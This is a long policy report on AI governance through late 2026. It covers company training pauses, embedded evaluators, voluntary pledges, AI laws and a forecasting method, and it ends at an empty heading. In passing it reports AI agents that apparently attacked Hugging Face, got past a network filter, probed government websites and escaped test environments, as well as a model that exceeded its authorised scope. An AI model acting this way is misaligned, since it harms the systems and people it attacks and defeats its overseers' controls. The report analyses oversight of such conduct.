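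- In August, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It held its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- In late September, OpenAI paused further training and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives the trigger as an agent that had got past a network filter.
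- OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The written policies explain some of this restraint. OpenAI's policy requires extra safeguards during development for any model at its "Critical" risk level. In August the company held back internal work on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, when it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level in cybersecurity. But Anthropic paused some training about six months after dropping its pledge, so at least some restraint didn't depend on a pledge.

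Outside pressure explains the timing better. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. Both companies could then expect questions from legislators, customers and possibly courts. The late September pause is harder to explain this way, because by OpenAI's account it followed a much smaller lapse than the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer, which would again suggest a response to exposure.

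Commercial risk also favors restraint. A model that exceeds its authority might damage a customer's systems, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could have been ordinary quality control. Fear of liability, concern for reputation and sincere worry about safety all grew in the same months, and nobody outside the companies can tell exactly how much each contributed. The most likely explanation is that the incidents and their expected costs prompted most of the restraint, while the policies influenced its form.

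A pledge to pause matters most when a danger is only a prediction and a competitor is close behind. The 2026 pauses are weak evidence about how firms would behave in that situation, because they generally followed an incident or a worrying test result. The pauses in August also lasted only weeks.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late, because incidents like the Hugging Face attack arise earlier in development. Outside evaluators also need enough time to do the work. Three researchers who investigated that attack had six days on site, and Mother Jones'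 *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers.

Anthropic has largely carried out its promise, though with only one team. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of access, with only METR in the top one. Evaluators in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

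Anthropic also named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company they assess. The old pollution audits in Gujarat had a similar conflict of interest.

OpenAI had not kept its promise by the end of November. On 16 November it announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Apollo Research describes "scoped rules of access" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

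| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | six people | six people for four months | six weeks from early December |
| Access | tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | selected models, training data and monitoring records | a handful of models and selected safety tests |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | OpenAI approves the staff in advance | OpenAI approves researchers in advance |
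| Publication | no prior approval, narrow redactions | OpenAI may redact confidential information | OpenAI may redact, and results on internal-only models stay private |

The other two pilots have limits too. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but with a narrower scope than it had proposed. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

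Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage the people most likely to know about a problem from contacting the team. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

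Some terms do protect the assessors' independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will report which access requests the company refused, and will give its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. Apollo can explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge, and the published terms support him on both points.

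These agreements show only that some evaluators have started work or have a date to start. The effect stage covers whether their findings change how a company trains or releases its models, and in November it was too early to tell.

### How firms differ from states

A firm can usually create an oversight body faster than a state can, but it can also weaken one more easily. The table shows the likely direction of each difference. These judgments rest mainly on individual cases because no study has measured the differences together.

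| Difference | In a firm | In a state | Chance that a firm's oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single command | one executive can often order a change | several institutions usually share power | raised for creating oversight, lowered for restraining the executive |
| Exposure to law | courts and regulators can compel it | few outside bodies can compel it | raised |
| Moving or being sold | it can relocate, merge or change owners | its territory and obligations usually remain | lowered |
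| Speed of reversal | days or weeks | often months or years | lowered |
| Measurability | detailed but mostly private records | uneven records, often more public | raised if outsiders can check the records |
| Need for consent | key staff and investors can leave | most citizens can't leave easily | lowered when oversight threatens their income |
| Competition | losing ground can threaten survival | states compete too, but rarely go out of business | usually lowered |

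A single chain of command let OpenAI stop training runs within days, and few legislatures could act that quickly. But that concentration of power is a drawback when the person at the top needs restraining. Where power is divided, as in most democracies, a court or an opposition party can object without first getting funding from the executive.

The clearest advantage firms have over states, for governance, is that they are subject to domestic law. Officials in two US states influenced OpenAI's restructuring, and in November 2026 California sued the company over what it called a loss of control in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The law can sometimes make voluntary promises enforceable too. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a US privacy order, which grew out of earlier claims that it had broken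 promises to its users. None of these actions required officials to enter another country or negotiate a treaty.

Internal oversight is less secure because a firm can be sold. Twitter had consulted an outside Trust and Safety Council since 2016, but dissolved it in December 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company that October. Firms can also change some of the laws that apply to them by moving their legal home. After a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package at the carmaker Tesla in 2024, Tesla's shareholders voted to move its legal home to Texas. But a firm that sells to Europeans must obey many European rules wherever it has its headquarters.

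Firms can reverse their decisions quickly, which lets them repair a badly designed check without waiting for a legislature. But for oversight meant to last, this speed is mostly a weakness. Google closed its council after nine days, while closures of American federal agencies peaked around the agencies' fifth year. A funding commitment of several years, like Meta's, makes reversal slower.

AI companies can record what their models do in far more detail than a new government can record what its police do. An evaluator with access to those records could check within days or weeks whether a safeguard works, instead of waiting years for a national index to change. Secrecy removes much of this advantage, because the company can choose which results to publish, and outsiders who can't read the records have little basis for challenging it.

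State-builders need enough of the population to regard the new government as legitimate, while a firm needs the cooperation of a much smaller group whose members can resign or sell their shares within days. In 2023, OpenAI's employees defeated their own board by threatening to resign. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for AI that analysed drone footage, and the company decided not to renew it. Staff can therefore strengthen oversight when they share its aims, but they have less reason to support it when it might reduce the value of their shares.

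Competition mostly weakens internal oversight, because a firm bears all the losses from a delay while the wider public receives much of the benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite competitors' behaviour in their safety policies as a reason to do less. Customers can strengthen oversight by refusing to buy unreliable products, but only against harms they would notice themselves. The nuclear operators who inspected each other's reactors faced much less pressure to weaken oversight because they competed so little.

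## What AI laws and pledges have achieved since 2023

Competition gives AI companies a reason to loosen the checks they place on themselves. Since 2023 they have also made promises to governments, and legislatures have passed laws written specifically for AI. Most of these arrangements are too new for a lack of results to mean much. An arrangement has failed if the promised step wasn't taken by its deadline, or if a body had the time and power to act but didn't. It is too early to judge duties that haven't started yet.

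Most proposed AI laws never pass. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in American state legislatures in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This adoption rate of about 12% includes failed attempts, which most figures on governance leave out. It is still rough, because the group lobbies against many such bills, legislators often file the same bill in both chambers, and a plan to study AI may count the same as a rule that binds developers.

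### Promises to the Biden White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included having people attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming), protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly what their models can and can't do. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

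In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each one, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every item and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The team settled the rest by discussion.

OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. The average was 52% in the first version of the paper and 54% in the version that Wang and colleagues published at a conference. The averages below come from the first version.

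| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | many companies got the points because they make no such models |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | eight of 16 companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | 11 of 16 scored zero, and none got full marks |

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged about 43%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better, much as some governments join treaties whose terms they already meet.

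Scores based on public disclosure can understate what companies have done. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could keep the other seven without disclosing anything and score zero on them. Companies have good reason not to publish details of how they protect their model weights, because those details would help a thief. They may also have no right to publish what they have shared with a government. The 17% score for weight security could therefore reflect either undisclosed good protection or poor protection.

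The scores can also be too high. Companies that make no audio or image models could still collect up to four of the 30 points for marking such content. A company with 11 points, including those four, would score 37%. Without those four indicators, it would have 7 points out of 26, or 27%.

The researchers also gave a company credit for a helpful step even when it did something else that worked against that step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies got a point for reporting what their models can do, which they would have wanted to advertise anyway.

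Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a company had done anything because of its promise. MIT Technology Review had asked the first seven signatories about their progress in 2024, and found steps on red-teaming and watermarking but less evidence of information sharing or public reporting. Wang and colleagues note that these findings largely agree with their own, but the magazine's evidence also came mostly from the companies.

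### The Seoul pledge and the 2026 accord

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Unlike the White House commitments, this pledge had a deadline. Each company was to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The policy was to explain what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level.

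METR, a nonprofit that now has staff inside Anthropic, keeps a list of such policies. By late 2025 it had found that 12 of the 20 signatories, and no other companies, had published one. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. It promised a final version within three months and took about six.

In the strongest promise in the Seoul text, companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising a pause in cases where a competitor is close behind. That is hard to reconcile with the pledge, but nobody has the authority to rule on whether it is a breach. Nobody had the authority to rule on an earlier accusation either. In August 2025, 60 British legislators accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published details of the safety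 tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and the dispute went no further.

In September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a one-page White House accord. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control:

- controls during training and deployment, partly to stop models from hacking other systems;
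- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems;
- an outside auditor who tests both;
- an independent committee of the board that reads the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

The AI Responsibility Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts it with a June order in which Trump set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release.

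The companies have since agreed to dates, which makes the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have held the first board committee meeting by then.

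CNA reports no date for publishing an audit. If the findings stay private, outsiders will again have to rely on what the companies choose to disclose. The companies will also hire their own auditors, which is how the polluting plants in Gujarat got flattering readings. But the first deadline had not arrived by early December, so it is too early to call the accord a failure.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

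The AI law with the longest track record, New York City's Local Law 144, is narrow. It covers software that scores or ranks job applicants, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group:

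impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool picks 30% of the women who apply and 50% of the men, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. About 5% of the employers had posted an audit, which looks like an almost complete failure.

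The true compliance rate could be much higher, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer without an audit may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't apply because a manager has the final say. The 18 audits would mean 45% compliance if the law covered only 40 of the 391 employers, and 9% if it covered 200. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since a missing audit doesn't show whether the employer broke the law. Employers also have a reason not to post an unfavourable audit, because rejected applicants could use it in a lawsuit.

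An agency with the power to demand records could have settled the question. A December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement by New York State's comptroller found that the responsible city agency relied mostly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

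This law comes closest to a clear failure among the AI laws. The enforcing agency had more than two years to act and could fine employers, though only $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. The comptroller's findings suggest that much of the fault lay with enforcement, which the city could improve without changing the law. We don't know whether the law made hiring fairer, and even perfect compliance wouldn't guarantee fairer hiring.

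### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Its heaviest rules are for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing. Developers must manage the systems' risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed most of them to December 2027. For AI inside products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028 (The National Law Review, July 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

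The European Commission, which enforces much of the Act, had argued that the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. That is a reasonable excuse, and a delay of 12 to 16 months is short compared with those for medicines or leaded petrol. But the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the developer later changes their design significantly, so each postponement increases the number of exempt systems. The American chemicals law of 1976 has the same weakness.

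Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are further along. They have applied to developers since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can fine a developer just for refusing to answer a request for information.

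The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, said the office had asked the largest companies how they use outside experts to test models and how they monitor models after release. She says in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies replied, and that in early November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had escaped their test environments.

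Virkkunen's account suggests that the regulator can get answers but still lacks information. The companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but she said the Commission had no overall picture, had learned of some cases from the press, and wanted to know how many incidents had happened in Europe. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect the Commission to open a formal investigation into each company in December or January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests for information. A case could depend on whether a research exemption applies, since the escapes happened during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could still treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment. Trump has accused the EU of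 using its technology laws against American companies, so a large fine would have political consequences.

The European Commission is not known to have fined anyone under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and regulators issued their largest GDPR fines years after that law took effect. It is too early to judge the Act at the compliance stage, but the establishment stage has gone fairly well.

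Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned the sale and use of AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used an older law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services. That law lets it pursue a few large distributors without first finding hundreds of small app makers.

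### California, New York, Illinois and Colorado

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company writes its own rules, but the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation for breaking them.

OpenAI published its framework in May 2026. In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused it of at least three violations that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, sets out the argument:

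1. The framework says that OpenAI will give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including "loss of control".
2. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra.
3. It published no tiers for any of them.
4. It did assess GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

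OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It said the older framework is the foundation of its approach and the newer one explains how its practices meet particular legal requirements. On that reading, the tiers needn't appear anywhere as long as OpenAI does the underlying safety work. The Midas Project's reading is closer to the framework's wording, as Forlini reports it. OpenAI might have assigned tiers without publishing them, but that would fit poorly with a law whose title promises transparency.

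No official finding on the allegation is known. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI, while not a finding, shows that state officials are willing to take a frontier developer to court in the new law's first year.

SB 53 gives companies an incentive to promise little, since a vague framework is harder to break than a detailed one. Its penalties are also small. Three violations at the maximum would cost $3 million, while a 3% fine under the EU's AI Act on a company with $20 billion in yearly sales would be $600 million.

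New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under California's law, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will oversee the act. Developers had to start registering in November 2026 (WXXI News, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, October 2026). Being part of an existing regulator should spare the office some of the difficulties of starting from scratch, but the office had nothing to enforce in 2026.

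Illinois law calls for outside audits of frontier developers, which neither California nor New York requires. No audit under the law is known to have been published, so the law's value still depends on who chooses the auditors and who reads their findings.

Colorado is the one state where a major AI law failed before it took effect. In May 2024 it passed the first broad American law on discrimination by AI systems, with duties due to start in February 2026. The legislature later delayed them to the end of June. xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the law. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give people notice. The privacy group EPIC complains in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that the new law drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

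The duties in Colorado's original AI law never applied to anyone. A researcher listing the AI laws in force in 2027 might count Colorado's as a success, though most of what the legislature first adopted is gone. The replacement may still do some good, but its aim is much more modest.

### Congress, and the older laws

Congress has passed a few narrow rules. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. But Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2026, as Keith (2026) notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

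The main dispute is whether a federal law should override state AI laws, which is called preemption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make one harder to keep. Colorado's retreat from its AI law may be an example, but the state had begun delaying the law before the order.

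The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July 2026, is the most advanced House bill on frontier AI. It covers only developers whose models need more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The original text would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

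Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, and in one exit poll 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a major factor in their vote. A federal AI law is now more likely than a year earlier. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls its scope and timing uncertain, since Trump can veto any bill. Passing a law may also take years, as it did with the American drug safety bill of 1933, which was pending for five.

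Older laws have cost AI companies far more than the new ones. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In 2024 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million under the GDPR, although Clearview rejects the regulator's authority over it. The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating several leading AI companies under its ordinary powers over unfair and deceptive practices.

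Any assessment of how well governments control AI should therefore include older laws as well as those written for AI. Copyright and privacy law already had courts, lawyers and decades of precedent. But they have little to do with whether an agent can break out of a test environment, which is the kind of harm the new laws are meant to address.

### The safety institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and advise the government. Neither institute got the legal power to demand access to a model or block its release.

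Late in 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Wang and colleagues gave only those two companies the point for sharing private information with the government, because of the companies' agreements with the American institute.

Both governments have since renamed their institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It kept its staff and most of its research but narrowed its focus to security risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and no longer covers bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests models by agreement with developers. It also assesses foreign AI systems and works against foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome.

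Under Lewis's definition of termination for federal agencies, the American institute was not terminated, because it stayed inside NIST, the government's standards agency. But it was rebranded less than five months after a president from the other party took office, and agencies in Lewis's data were also more likely to be terminated after a change of party.

Britain's governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. Those rules might have given the institute legal powers, but the government's September 2026 *Artificial intelligence update* listed no bill to introduce them. Both institutes have therefore reached the establishment stage as research bodies, but neither was ever adopted as a regulator. Their access depends on the companies' consent, which a company can withdraw when the results might embarrass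 it.

### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to begin a regular dialogue. The channel is meant to help if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid and Chinese officials had to decide whether the country was under attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked what would count as an "incident" and who would staff each end of the channel. Neither government had answered publicly by mid-November.

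The leaders met again in Shenzhen that month. Trump announced afterwards that they would create "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That is broader than a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

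The known commitments are shallow, as Downs and his colleagues used the word. Neither government has said it wants machines to start wars, so a promise not to let them requires little change in their behavior, and neither could easily verify the other's compliance. The incident channel may be more useful because both sides benefit from it whatever their other disagreements, but it needs staff and an agreed procedure before it can work.

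### How far each arrangement had got by December 2026

There is no good evidence that any law or pledge in the table has affected the harm it was meant to reduce, and for most of them it is too early to expect any. The clearest failures are Colorado's original law, the enforcement of New York City's law, and the Seoul signatories that missed their deadline.

| Arrangement | Stage reached | Main evidence | Verdict |
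|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | adoption, with partial compliance | average disclosure score of 52% | no checking body; effect unknown |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | adoption, with partial compliance | 12 of 20 companies had published a policy by late 2025 | failed for those that missed the deadline |
| White House accord, 2026 | adoption | first milestones due 31 December 2026 | too new |
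| New York City hiring law | establishment | 18 audits from 391 employers; two complaints in two years | enforcement failed; true compliance unknown |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | establishment | information requests since August 2026; no known fine | too new |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | adoption | postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | late, and too new to judge |
| EU ban on "nudification" systems | establishment | in force since 2 December 2026 | too new |
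| California SB 53 | establishment | three alleged violations, which OpenAI disputes | compliance contested |
| New York RAISE Act | adoption, with an oversight office being built | in force from January 2027 | too new |
| Illinois audits | adoption | no published audit known | too new |
| Colorado's 2024 law | adoption | replaced before its duties began | failed before establishment |
| US federal frontier law | none | FRONTIER Act under revision | not adopted |
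| British and American institutes | establishment, as testing bodies | new names, narrower or changed mandates, no power to compel | working, but only by consent |
| US–China incident channel and guardrails | announced | no public definition of an incident | too new |

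## Turning the records into an estimate for AI

Because most AI laws and pledges are too new to judge, anyone estimating how they will turn out has to rely mainly on older cases. Flyvbjerg could place a new road in a distribution of 172 finished ones. Nobody has a comparable collection for AI governance, so a forecaster has to combine several imperfect reference classes and then adjust for what is different about AI. The procedure has four steps:

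1. State the outcome, the stage and the deadline precisely enough that two people would later agree on whether it happened.
2. Choose reference classes whose success rates measure that outcome.
3. Weight each class by how closely it resembles the new case, and average the rates.
4. Adjust the average for features that set the new case apart.

The formula for the third step is

p = Σ wᵢpᵢ

where pᵢ is the success rate in class i, wᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. If one class has a rate of 20% and a weight of 0.75, and another has a rate of 40% and a weight of 0.25, the estimate is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40% = 25%.

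The fourth step uses odds, the chance of success relative to the chance of failure. A probability of 25% is odds of 1:3. The forecaster multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = prior odds × (how common the evidence is among successes ÷ how common it is among failures)

Suppose 60% of successful regulators had independent funding, compared with 30% of failed ones. Independent funding is then twice as common among successful regulators, so it doubles the odds of success. Odds of 1:3, a probability of 25%, become 2:3, a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 40%. Doubling the probability instead would wrongly give 50%, and would turn a 60% chance into an impossible 120%.

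A feature of AI justifies adjusting the estimate only if most past cases lacked it. Industry lobbying, for example, does not justify an adjustment, because the record of past regulation already reflects it. If features tend to occur together, multiplying by a separate ratio for each would count the same evidence twice.

The choice of weights can matter more than anything else. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) combined reference classes in different ways to estimate the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction by 2070. The results ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Weights matter this much only when the classes disagree widely.

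Averaging works only for rates that measure the same stage. About 12% of state AI bills became law in 2025, and 61% of the federal rules that Harrington and colleagues could judge achieved roughly the predicted reduction in pollution or exposure. Their average, about 37%, isn't the probability of any outcome. For an outcome that requires both stages, the forecaster has to estimate the probability of each and multiply them.

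### Starting estimates for three targets

All the weights and estimates below are the author's own, meant to illustrate how the method works and which assumptions matter. Other people could defend different numbers.

Take first a voluntary pledge with a deadline, signed by several frontier developers. It succeeds if more than half of them meet its main promise on time. The RSPB's review is the broadest source. Among the schemes it could score for compliance, 36% had more than half of their firms complying or their targets met. AI pledges are a closer match, but there are very few of them:

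- The result for the Seoul commitments is unclear, because 12 of the 20 companies had published a policy by late 2025 but at least one of them was late.
- The 2023 White House commitments are borderline, because companies scored about half of the available points on average.
- The promise to embed outside evaluators failed, because only one of the two companies had largely kept it by the end of November.

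That is zero to two successes in three, so the middle value of one in three, or 33%, is a reasonable figure for this class. With weights of 0.6 for the RSPB's schemes and 0.4 for the AI pledges, the estimate is 0.6 × 36% + 0.4 × 33% = 35%. Changing the weights can only move the estimate between 33% and 36%, but counting zero successes would lower it to 22%, and counting two would raise it to 48%.

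The estimate depends even more on how success is defined. Only 22% of the schemes that the RSPB rated for ambition had more than weak targets. If a pledge has a 35% chance of being kept, and ambition and compliance are unrelated, the chance that it is both demanding and kept is about 8% (35% × 22%). The true figure is probably lower, because demanding pledges are harder to keep.

Here, a national frontier AI law succeeds if Congress passes binding rules for frontier developers by the end of 2031 and an independent comparison shows, within five years of passage, that the developers' conduct has changed. This requires two estimates, one for passage and one for the change in conduct. Changed conduct is what Raustiala calls effectiveness, and it is easier to achieve than a reduction in harm.

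The 12% rate for state bills doesn't fit the adoption stage, because only one of many federal bills has to pass, and Congress has five years to pass it. In two of the seven histories of late regulation (29%), governments made a binding rule within ten years of a credible warning. More recently, politicians in six jurisdictions have seriously considered rules for frontier developers, and four of the six (67%) have adopted some. Those four are the EU, California, New York and Illinois, while Britain and the US Congress have not adopted any. Both lists are short and hand-picked. Weighting them equally gives an estimate of 48% for adoption.

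Harrington's sample gives 61% for the effect on conduct. Only two AI laws have had long enough to fail, New York City's hiring law and Colorado's original law, and neither has a demonstrated effect. Zero out of two would imply that success is impossible, so forecasters often add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to such a small sample, which gives one in four, or 25%. Weighting Harrington's rules at 0.6 and the AI laws at 0.4 gives an estimate of 47%.

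The chance of passing both stages is 48% × 47%, or about 23%. If adoption followed the older histories alone and the AI laws had a weight of 0.7, the chance would fall to 10%. If adoption followed the recent jurisdictions alone and Harrington's rules had a weight of 0.8, it would rise to 36%.

The last target, a treaty with verified limits, is met if the United States and China both belong, by the end of 2036, to a binding agreement that restricts frontier AI and lets outsiders check compliance. One possible reference class is nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberweapons and armed drones. None came under broad international limits with inspections within 15 years of its first use in modern conflict. With the same correction for small samples, zero in five becomes an estimate of one in seven, or 14%.

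The Montreal Protocol is a more hopeful comparison. Governments agreed to binding limits 13 years after the first warning, and independent air measurements later exposed a breach. But nobody has counted the failed negotiations on similar problems, so any success rate for this class is a guess. A guess of 30%, given a weight of 0.2 against 0.8 for the weapons, brings the estimate to 17%. Equal weights would give 22%.

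### What could make AI easier to govern

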